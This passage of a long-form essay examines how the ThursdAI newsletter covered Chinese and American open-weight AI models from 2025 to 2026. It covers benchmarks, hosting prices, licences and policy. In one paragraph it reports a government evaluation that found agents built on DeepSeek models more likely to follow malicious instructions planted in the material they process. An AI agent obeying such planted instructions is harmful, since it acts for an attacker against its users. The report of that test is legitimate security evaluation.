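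Volkov announced that Qwen3-Coder had scored 69.6 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, and compared this with K2's 65 a week earlier and the 53 of Devstral, a model from the French company Mistral, the week before that. Part of the gain over K2 came from test conditions. C# Corner's *Qwen3-Coder* notes that the 69.6 came from a run of up to 500 turns, a turn being one action by the model and its result. DeepLearning.AI's *Qwen3’s Agentic Advance* gives scores with 100 turns for every model, which were 67 per cent for Qwen3-Coder, 65.4 for K2 and 68 for Claude Sonnet 4. Qwen's lead over K2 was under two points in these results, but they justify Volkov's remark that the new model performed at "Sonnet level", a claim he had made too early for K2.

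### Weights & Biases starts selling the models

Volkov now had a direct commercial interest in how developers received these models. Weights & Biases launched an inference service, which runs models for paying customers over the internet, and offered K2 on it within three days of the model's release. He wrote that he had waited two and a half years to say "We're no longer GPU poor!" and offered $50 in credit to 20 readers. The following week the service offered the new Qwen models on the day they came out, and Volkov was "very very proud" to add that he now helped decide which models it hosted.

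He was open about all this, but his praise and his advertising had become hard to separate. On 31 July he called the new 235-billion-parameter reasoning model "absolutely the best reasoner among the open source models", and in the next sentence told readers that his company was hosting it at "crazy prices".

Weights & Biases charged $0.10 per million tokens for the 235-billion-parameter models, for both input and output. *Qwen3's Agentic Advance* lists Alibaba's own rates as $0.70 for input and $2.80 for output, or $8.40 for output from the reasoning version. A host can undercut a developer like this only because the weights are open, and the lower price is one of the more concrete benefits in Volkov's coverage.

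His favourite illustration was a benchmark run by Ravenwolf. It cost 22 cents with the hosted Qwen reasoning model and, Volkov wrote, would have cost $150 with Claude Opus. "That's not a typo", he added. The figures are possible. At $0.10 per million, 22 cents buys 2.2 million tokens. With Opus, that many tokens would cost $33 if they were all input and $165 if they were all output. For the bill to be $150, nearly nine tenths would have to be output, which is plausible for a model that reasons at length about short questions.

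Still, the comparison favors Qwen. It assumes that Opus would have written as many tokens, and it uses Anthropic's most expensive model. Sonnet would have cost about $30. More importantly, most of the difference comes from the host, Weights & Biases, which charged about 75 times less than Alibaba, the company that made the model. At Alibaba's own prices, the same mix of tokens would have cost nearly $17, about a ninth of the price of Opus. Volkov didn't say how long the Weights & Biases price would last or how the two models scored on the run, which a reader would need to know before switching.

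### "Completely dominate"

In the same newsletter, Volkov wrote that Chinese companies "completely dominate the open source AI field right now". Alibaba had released three more Qwen models that week. Two were small enough to run at home, and they came out a week after Lin had dodged a question about small models on the show. The third, a large reasoning model, ranked first among open models on Artificial Analysis. The Chinese companies Z.ai and StepFun had also released strong models, GLM-4.5 and Step3 respectively.

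Others who followed these releases closely agreed. Willison (2025) wrote on 30 July that it had become "undeniable" that the best open-weight models came from Chinese labs, and that Qwen, Moonshot and Z.ai had "positively smoked" Mistral, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama that month. He has no hosting service to promote, so he is a useful check on Volkov. The claim was sound for large language models, but "completely" goes too far for the field as a whole. In his own July newsletters, Volkov praised tiny models from Liquid AI, speech recognition from Mistral and an image model from Black Forest Labs, all Western and available to download.

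Lambert had seen the same pattern two weeks earlier, and it worried him much more. He argued in Interconnects that K2 proved DeepSeek was not uniquely capable, and that limits on chips would slow Chinese companies but not stop them. In his view, the best open model from an American company was "maybe" Llama 4 Maverick, and three Chinese organisations had released obviously more useful models on more permissive terms. He wanted new funding for open research in the United States and Europe, and warned that for the West "this is what losing looks like". Volkov described almost the same facts as "fireworks". He writes mainly for people who want good models to build with, and who is ahead matters less to them.

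The White House published its AI Action Plan, with some 90 proposals for securing American dominance in AI, in the same week that Qwen3-Coder came out. Volkov described the plan as a bold move to counter competition, "especially from China", and was most excited by its explicit support for open-source and open-weight models. He was also relieved by its approach to regulation, having worried on earlier shows about a moratorium. His guest Joseph Nelson, head of the computer-vision company Roboflow, had come from the announcement in Washington. Volkov cheered both the American plan and the Chinese models in the same newsletter, and didn't ask whether helping to popularise Chinese models worked against the plan's aim.

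Volkov did criticize how Z.ai promoted GLM-4.5, using a single score that blended many benchmarks. The episode's title called this "chart crimes", and Volkov objected that nobody could replicate the score. A blended score also hides where a model is weak, and the ranking can change with the choice of tests and the weight given to each. He still placed the model itself very close to Qwen's reasoning model.

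### gpt-oss and DeepSeek V3.1

On 5 August, the American company OpenAI responded with gpt-oss, two open-weight reasoning models of about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters under the Apache 2.0 licence. Volkov called it a historic week for OpenAI and reported that many people were glad to see the West "back in the game", but he described the reviews as "a fairly mixed bag". The models did well at maths and code but badly at creative writing and in languages other than English, and some people suspected that OpenAI had trained them only on synthetic text. Willison (2025), however, found them "very impressive".

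Volkov was on holiday and had not yet tested the models himself, so this was a summary of other people's opinions. Paech, one of his main sources on both K2 and gpt-oss, had admired K2's writing but was unimpressed by gpt-oss, which is some evidence that Volkov was not simply harder on an American model. He also reported these doubts while his employer, Weights & Biases, was selling access to gpt-oss, at $0.05 for the small model and $0.15 for the large one, and he advertised it in the same newsletter.

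On 21 August DeepSeek released V3.1, which combined V3's quick answers and R1's reasoning in one model. Volkov called this "hybrid reasoning mode done right", a month after he had welcomed Alibaba's decision to abandon hybrid reasoning. He didn't try to reconcile these views. Both companies could have been right, because the result depends on how well a developer does the training. But the figures he gave compared V3.1 with R1, so they aren't evidence of whether two separate models would have been better still.

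His case for V3.1 was otherwise the most practical he had made for a Chinese model. A developer could use the same model to plan with reasoning on and carry out the plan with reasoning off. On the 2025 AIME problems it scored 88.4 per cent with about 15,000 tokens of reasoning, while R1 had scored 87.5 with about 22,000. It could use tools such as web search while reasoning. DeepSeek's service also accepted requests in Anthropic's format, so people could try V3.1 in software built for Claude with little extra work. V3.1 solved 66 per cent of SWE-bench Verified without reasoning, about the same as K2 and less than Qwen3-Coder, and Volkov didn't claim a record for it. He mentioned that it would soon be available from Weights & Biases.

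Two weeks later he found another argument for open weights. After users complained that Claude Opus seemed "dumber", Anthropic admitted that an infrastructure change had made it worse for about three days. Volkov wrote that this was "not okay" and that it strengthened the case for open models that people host themselves, since nobody else can alter them. He is right about self-hosting, but few of his readers had the hardware to run V3.1 or K2, and those who rented the models from a company such as Weights & Biases would still depend on that company to leave them unchanged.

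## DeepSeek V4, later Kimi models and the American response, September 2025 to December 2026

The AI Action Plan that Volkov had welcomed in July 2025 called for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, to test Chinese models. At the end of September, CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek's R1 and V3.1. It concluded that they trailed the best American models in performance and security. They also weren't always cheaper, since a small OpenAI model could do similar work for less. CAISI found that agents built on DeepSeek's models were much more likely to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were processing. CAISI belongs to a government that wants American companies to win, so its choice of tests deserves scrutiny. But MMLU-Pro and SWE-bench don't measure vulnerability to planted instructions, and hosting the weights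 yourself doesn't fix it.

That same week Volkov put "DeepSeek innovates attention" in the title of his episode. He was referring to a method of handling long texts with less computation. When V4 came out, he was more interested in that method than in DeepSeek's benchmark scores.

Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning version of K2, on 6 November. In his title that week, Volkov described it as shaking up open source. Willison (2025) reports in *Kimi K2 Thinking* that Moonshot claimed a record on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and said the model could make 200 to 300 tool calls in a row while staying on task. Willison again described the modified MIT licence as "not quite open source".

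Moonshot reported a score of 44.9 per cent on the exam. A LessWrong post also called *Kimi K2 Thinking* cited an outside ranking that gave the model 23.9, still enough for second place, and warned that developers' own scores often differ from other people's. The two figures probably differ here because Moonshot's 44.9 was for the model with tools such as web search. Its own score without them was also 23.9.

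The model was easier to run than K2 because Moonshot had trained it to work with 4-bit weights. Willison reported that Awni Hannun, again using two Mac Studios, had it running at about 15 tokens a second. At that speed, Hannun's 3,500-token test takes nearly four minutes. CNBC quoted a source who said the model cost $4.6 million to train, but could not verify this. Like DeepSeek's $5.6 million, the figure means little unless we know which work it covers, and it isn't clear whether it includes training the original K2.

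### DeepSeek V3.2 and its gold medals

In the week ending 4 December, DeepSeek released V3.2 and a variant called V3.2-Speciale. "The whale is back, folks!" Volkov wrote that day, describing an open model that rivalled GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro "with actual gold medal Olympiad wins". He said he was torn between it and Claude Opus 4.5, which had fixed bugs that Gemini 3 had put into his code, as his favourite release of the week.

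Volkov's praise conflated two models, Speciale and the regular V3.2. Speciale achieved the medal-level results, scoring 35 out of 42 on the International Mathematical Olympiad and 96 per cent on AIME, compared with 94 for GPT-5. But it couldn't use tools, as Ravenwolf pointed out from DeepSeek's documentation. The regular V3.2 could, and it solved 73.1 per cent of SWE-bench Verified. Developers therefore had to choose between the two, as Volkov explained further down.

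He called the price of 28 cents per million tokens "absolutely ridiculous" for this level of performance, without distinguishing input from output tokens. LDJ pointed out on the show that DeepSeek had admitted its model used reasoning tokens less efficiently than Gemini 3, which narrows the price advantage.

V3.2 used the attention method DeepSeek had introduced at the end of September. An ordinary language model compares each new token with every earlier one, so the work per token grows with the length of the text. DeepSeek's model first runs a scoring step that takes little compute over the earlier tokens, then makes the full comparison with only the 2,048 it scores as most relevant. In a text of 128,000 tokens, that is less than 2 per cent. The overall saving is much smaller, because the scoring step still covers every earlier token and the other parts of the model need as much compute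 as before. Volkov reported that V3.2 was two to three times cheaper to run at that length, with no loss of performance.

### Whether origin matters

On the same show, Volkov asked Lucas Atkins, the technology chief of the American company Arcee, why anyone should care where a model comes from. Atkins said that individual developers needn't care and should use whatever works best, but that large companies' legal and compliance teams increasingly asked where a model had been trained, which was slowing adoption.

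Atkins had a commercial interest, since Arcee had just released models trained entirely on American infrastructure, but he still called DeepSeek "the GOAT" (greatest of all time) for its architecture, which he said Mistral and Moonshot had both followed. Arcee had previously built on other companies' open weights, and he disliked having a business that depended on someone else continuing to release them, a risk that also exists with American suppliers.

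A week later Volkov had usage figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. It had analysed 100 trillion tokens of traffic with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and open models accounted for 30 per cent of it. DeepSeek's models had processed 14 trillion tokens, Qwen 5.6 trillion and Meta's Llama about 4 trillion. Peleg cautioned that OpenRouter attracts people who are trying out new models, so its traffic may not reflect steady use. In August 2026, Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) gave better evidence of corporate adoption. It reported that Thomson Reuters had built an in-house model on a system adapted from one of Alibaba's.

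Volkov was just as pleased with American open models. On 18 December he picked Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano as the most important open release of the week. It had 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, and ran 1.5 to 3.3 times faster than competitors such as Qwen3. He was more impressed that Nvidia had also published its training data and recipes, and wrote, "This is what 'Open AI' should actually look like." By this standard, Nvidia's release was more open than those of DeepSeek and Moonshot, which publish weights and technical reports but not their training data.

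Volkov's review of 2025, published on Christmas Day, said that Chinese labs had "dominated open source" and had released the year's best open weights "despite chip restrictions". It also repeated the claim that R1 was 50 times cheaper than o1. Volkov disclosed that Claude Opus 4.5 had written most of the text, so it is weak evidence of his considered view of export controls.

### Kimi K2.5 and trouble at Qwen

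Moonshot released its next model, Kimi K2.5, on 27 January 2026, and Volkov wrote in his title for the week that it "surprises". K2 had handled only text. Willison (2026) explained in *Kimi K2.5* that Moonshot had continued training K2 on about 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and images, roughly as many as it had used to train K2 originally. Moonshot also taught the model to divide a task among several copies of itself, which it called an agent swarm.

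On 13 February, eight days after Volkov covered the launch of Claude Opus 4.6, he headlined an episode "Open source just pulled up to Opus 4.6 — at 1/20th the price". That month Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, including Moonshot, of distilling its models. Latent Space (2026), an AI newsletter, mentioned the accusation in April but said Moonshot was doing far more than making open copies of American models. It credited Moonshot with leading the Chinese open-model labs all year, while DeepSeek stayed silent.

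In early March, Junyang Lin, who had been the show's guide to Alibaba's Qwen models for two years, announced on Twitter that he was leaving. ThursdAI described an uproar that led Alibaba's chief executive to intervene. Volkov later wrote that reports of restructuring at Alibaba had made "many of us" doubt its commitment to open releases.

This is why the licence excited him more than the scores when Qwen 3.6 arrived on 16 April. The first model had 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, and came under Apache 2.0. "They answered!" Volkov wrote. He repeated Alibaba's claim that it beat the older Qwen 3.5 27B on several tests, and liked its results on a personal-assistant benchmark that Alibaba had not yet published. The release was good news for people with modest hardware, and a 27-billion-parameter version followed within a week. But the doubts were not entirely settled, because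 Alibaba could give away small models and still keep its largest ones to itself.

He was also reading licences more closely than he had read K2's the previous July. In the same newsletter he noted that MiniMax, another Chinese company, had released M2.7 as open weights but required permission for commercial use.

### Kimi K2.6, or Opus in a data center

A week later, Volkov called Kimi K2.6 "Opus at home (if you have a data center)". The caveat made this more accurate than "Sonnet at home", since K2.6 was as large as K2.

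Outside tests put it fairly close to Claude Opus 4.7. *Kimi K2.6 matches open Qwen3.6 Max and DeepSeek V4* reports that it scored 1,529 on a web-development leaderboard based on blind votes, placing sixth of 67 models. Opus scored 1,565. By the usual formula for such ratings, a 36-point gap means that people would prefer Opus about 55 times in 100.

K2.6 was also much less likely than K2.5 to give a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. Artificial Analysis found that, among the general-knowledge questions each model failed to get right, K2.5 gave a wrong answer 65 per cent of the time, K2.6 39 per cent and Opus 4.7 36 per cent. Moonshot's own publicity was less informative because it combined wins and ties, advertising a 68.6 per cent "win+tie" rate against Gemini 3.1 Pro in interface design.

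### DeepSeek V4 and the cost of a long memory

DeepSeek ended its silence on 24 April by releasing V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters (49 billion active), and the smaller V4-Flash, which has 284 billion (13 billion active). Both accept a million tokens and have the standard MIT licence. Willison (2026), in *DeepSeek V4*, thought Pro was now the largest open-weight model and summed up the release as "almost on the frontier, a fraction of the price". Pro takes up 865 gigabytes and Flash 160.

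Volkov reported the following Thursday that V4-Pro had set a record on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, and had scored 80.6 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, "basically tied" with the 80.8 of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The difference is one problem out of 500. But Handy AI's *Model Drop* pointed out that Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 had shipped by the time V4 appeared, and that DeepSeek had compared V4 with their predecessors. Volkov had covered both launches in the previous two weeks. In his Thursday newsletter he also noted that a preview of Baidu's ERNIE 5.1 was the top Chinese model on the Arena text leaderboard, in thirteenth place.

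He didn't oversell the scores, though. He wrote that V4 "doesn't overwhelm with evals performance", and his heading praised its "insane attention innovations" instead.

Long contexts take a lot of computing and memory, which is a problem for agents, models that work through a task in many steps with tools. Each file an agent reads and each command it runs adds text, and the model has to take account of all of it when it writes the next token. It also has to keep data about every earlier token in memory. V4 compresses groups of earlier tokens into single entries, so it has less to store and search. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* reports that at a million tokens V4-Pro needs 27 per cent of the computing per token that V3.2 did.

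Volkov's remarks about other models show why he cared. He runs agents himself, and that spring one of them bought him a wedding present. In May he reminded readers that models advertised with a million tokens of context tend to "fall apart after about 200K", and said that better reasoning over long texts was exactly what he wanted. V4's design makes long contexts cheaper to run, but neither the 27 per cent figure nor SWE-bench shows how well the model reasons over them.

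DeepSeek had practical reasons to economise. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* relays Chinese reporting that the company had put off work on image generation mainly because it was short of computing power and cash. DeepSeek was also seeking outside investment and had lost core staff to Tencent, ByteDance and others. This fits the argument that limits on chips slow Chinese companies but also push them to be more efficient, though the shortage of cash had other causes.

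### Nemotron 3 Ultra

Nvidia released Nemotron 3 Ultra during the ThursdAI broadcast of 4 June, and Nvidia's Chris Alexiuk was on the show to explain it. The model has 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active. Volkov called it "a huge huge win for the US AI ecosystem". He wrote that it was the highest-scoring open-weight model from the United States, but "not the best thinker".

Nvidia's model addresses the same problem as V4 in a different way. Many of its layers replace attention with a running summary of fixed size, so the computation they need for each new token doesn't grow as the text gets longer. Volkov wrote that step 300 of an agent's task therefore runs as fast as step 3. This slightly overstates the benefit, because the model still has some attention layers. Nvidia's main claim was that on tasks with long outputs, the model produced text 5.9 times faster than GLM-5.1,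 an open model from China's Z.ai.

Nvidia again published training data and recipes, which Volkov called "absolutely bonkers". CoreWeave sold access to the model from the first day, and Volkov recommended the service in the same passage. Nvidia supplies CoreWeave's chips and owns part of the company, so he had at least as much commercial reason to like this model as any Chinese one.

Microsoft announced a trillion-parameter reasoning model that week, and Volkov suggested that the company might be a "second tier frontier lab". Microsoft stressed that it had not used distillation, which Volkov said "felt important for them to say", given the company's special access to OpenAI's models.

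### Washington takes Claude Fable away

In mid-June the US government barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdrew them from everyone. Volkov had been using Fable constantly, and he openly mourned its loss in ThursdAI's *Fable Got Banned, Open Source Delivered*. Two open models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 Code, had arrived to fill what he called "a Fable shaped hole in our hearts". He mentioned that CoreWeave offered the Kimi model "with crazy speeds".

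In his most direct comment on AI and nationality, Volkov wrote that people faced "a real gap in intelligence" based on their citizenship for the first time. He asked readers to imagine building a company on a model that a foreign government could switch off with one letter. Peter Gostev, a guest from the leaderboard company Arena, thought the order was bad for American business and disastrous for Europe, which has very few strong labs.

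This is a stronger case for open weights than the temporary fault in Claude was the previous September. A government can stop a company from serving a model, but it can't easily recall files that thousands of people have already downloaded. The unreliable supplier here was also American, which reverses the usual worry about Chinese models. But Volkov didn't claim that GLM or Kimi was as good as Fable, and he ended the item by asking the government to give Fable back.

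His title the next week was "GLM 5.2 total victory: the week open source won and nobody panicked", an obvious contrast with the market's reaction to R1. By 9 July, in ThursdAI's *AI WorldCup (or superbowl?)* (2026), he was celebrating a week led by American companies and counted five US frontier labs, now that SpaceXAI and Meta had caught up.

### Kimi K3 and the frontier

Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 during that contest. The title of the 16 July ThursdAI episode includes "Kimi K3 at 2.8T", referring to the model's 2.8 trillion parameters. The available record of the show ends with that episode, before K3's weights came out, and doesn't include Volkov's opinions of K3's test results, Qwen 3.8 or DeepSeek V4.1.

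Scientific American reported that demand for K3 was so high that Moonshot ran out of computing capacity and stopped taking new subscriptions three days after the launch. Moonshot released the weights in late July, as promised, and Latent Space (2026) wrote that several independent tests had confirmed that K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8. That made K3 the best open-weight model.

K3 was just short of the frontier, if that means the best models available at the time, though it was closer than sceptics of open models might have expected. In the Artificial Analysis results that Latent Space covered at the launch, it came behind Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus 4.8 was a less demanding comparison, because it was two months old by then and had never been Anthropic's strongest model.

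K3's licence was a bigger change than its scores. K2's had only required very large products to display the model's name. K3's requires large hosting businesses to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot, a clause aimed at companies like Volkov's employer. Few people can run K3 themselves, because it would fill about 1.4 terabytes even at 4 bits per parameter. Most users therefore depend on hosts. Competition among hosts had made earlier Chinese models cheap, and Moonshot can now influence that competition.

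The launch also revived the American argument about open weights. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, warned that a world dominated by them could lead to "full AI communism", which he called a dystopian hellscape. OpenAI sells closed models, but within days it signed a public letter on open weights that Anthropic declined to sign. A month later, Fortune judged that American open releases had generally not matched K3's scale or its appeal to developers.

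Alibaba had meanwhile produced a model that people could run at home. In August, Willison (2026) called it "truly astonishing" in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. It had about a sixtieth as many parameters as an updated DeepSeek V4-Pro but scored only one point lower, and by November Willison was using it on his laptop. The index combines many tests, so a small model can match a large one overall and still know far fewer facts. Even so, Volkov's old "at home" boast fits this model better than any Kimi model.

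In the autumn Moonshot put Kimi K3.1 Pro on its paid service and promised to release the weights by 4 November. The model scored roughly level with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on Moonshot's own benchmarks. Willison (2026) gave the price as $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, half the price of Opus 5.5 but the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Moonshot had charged $0.60 and $2.50 for K2 fifteen months earlier.
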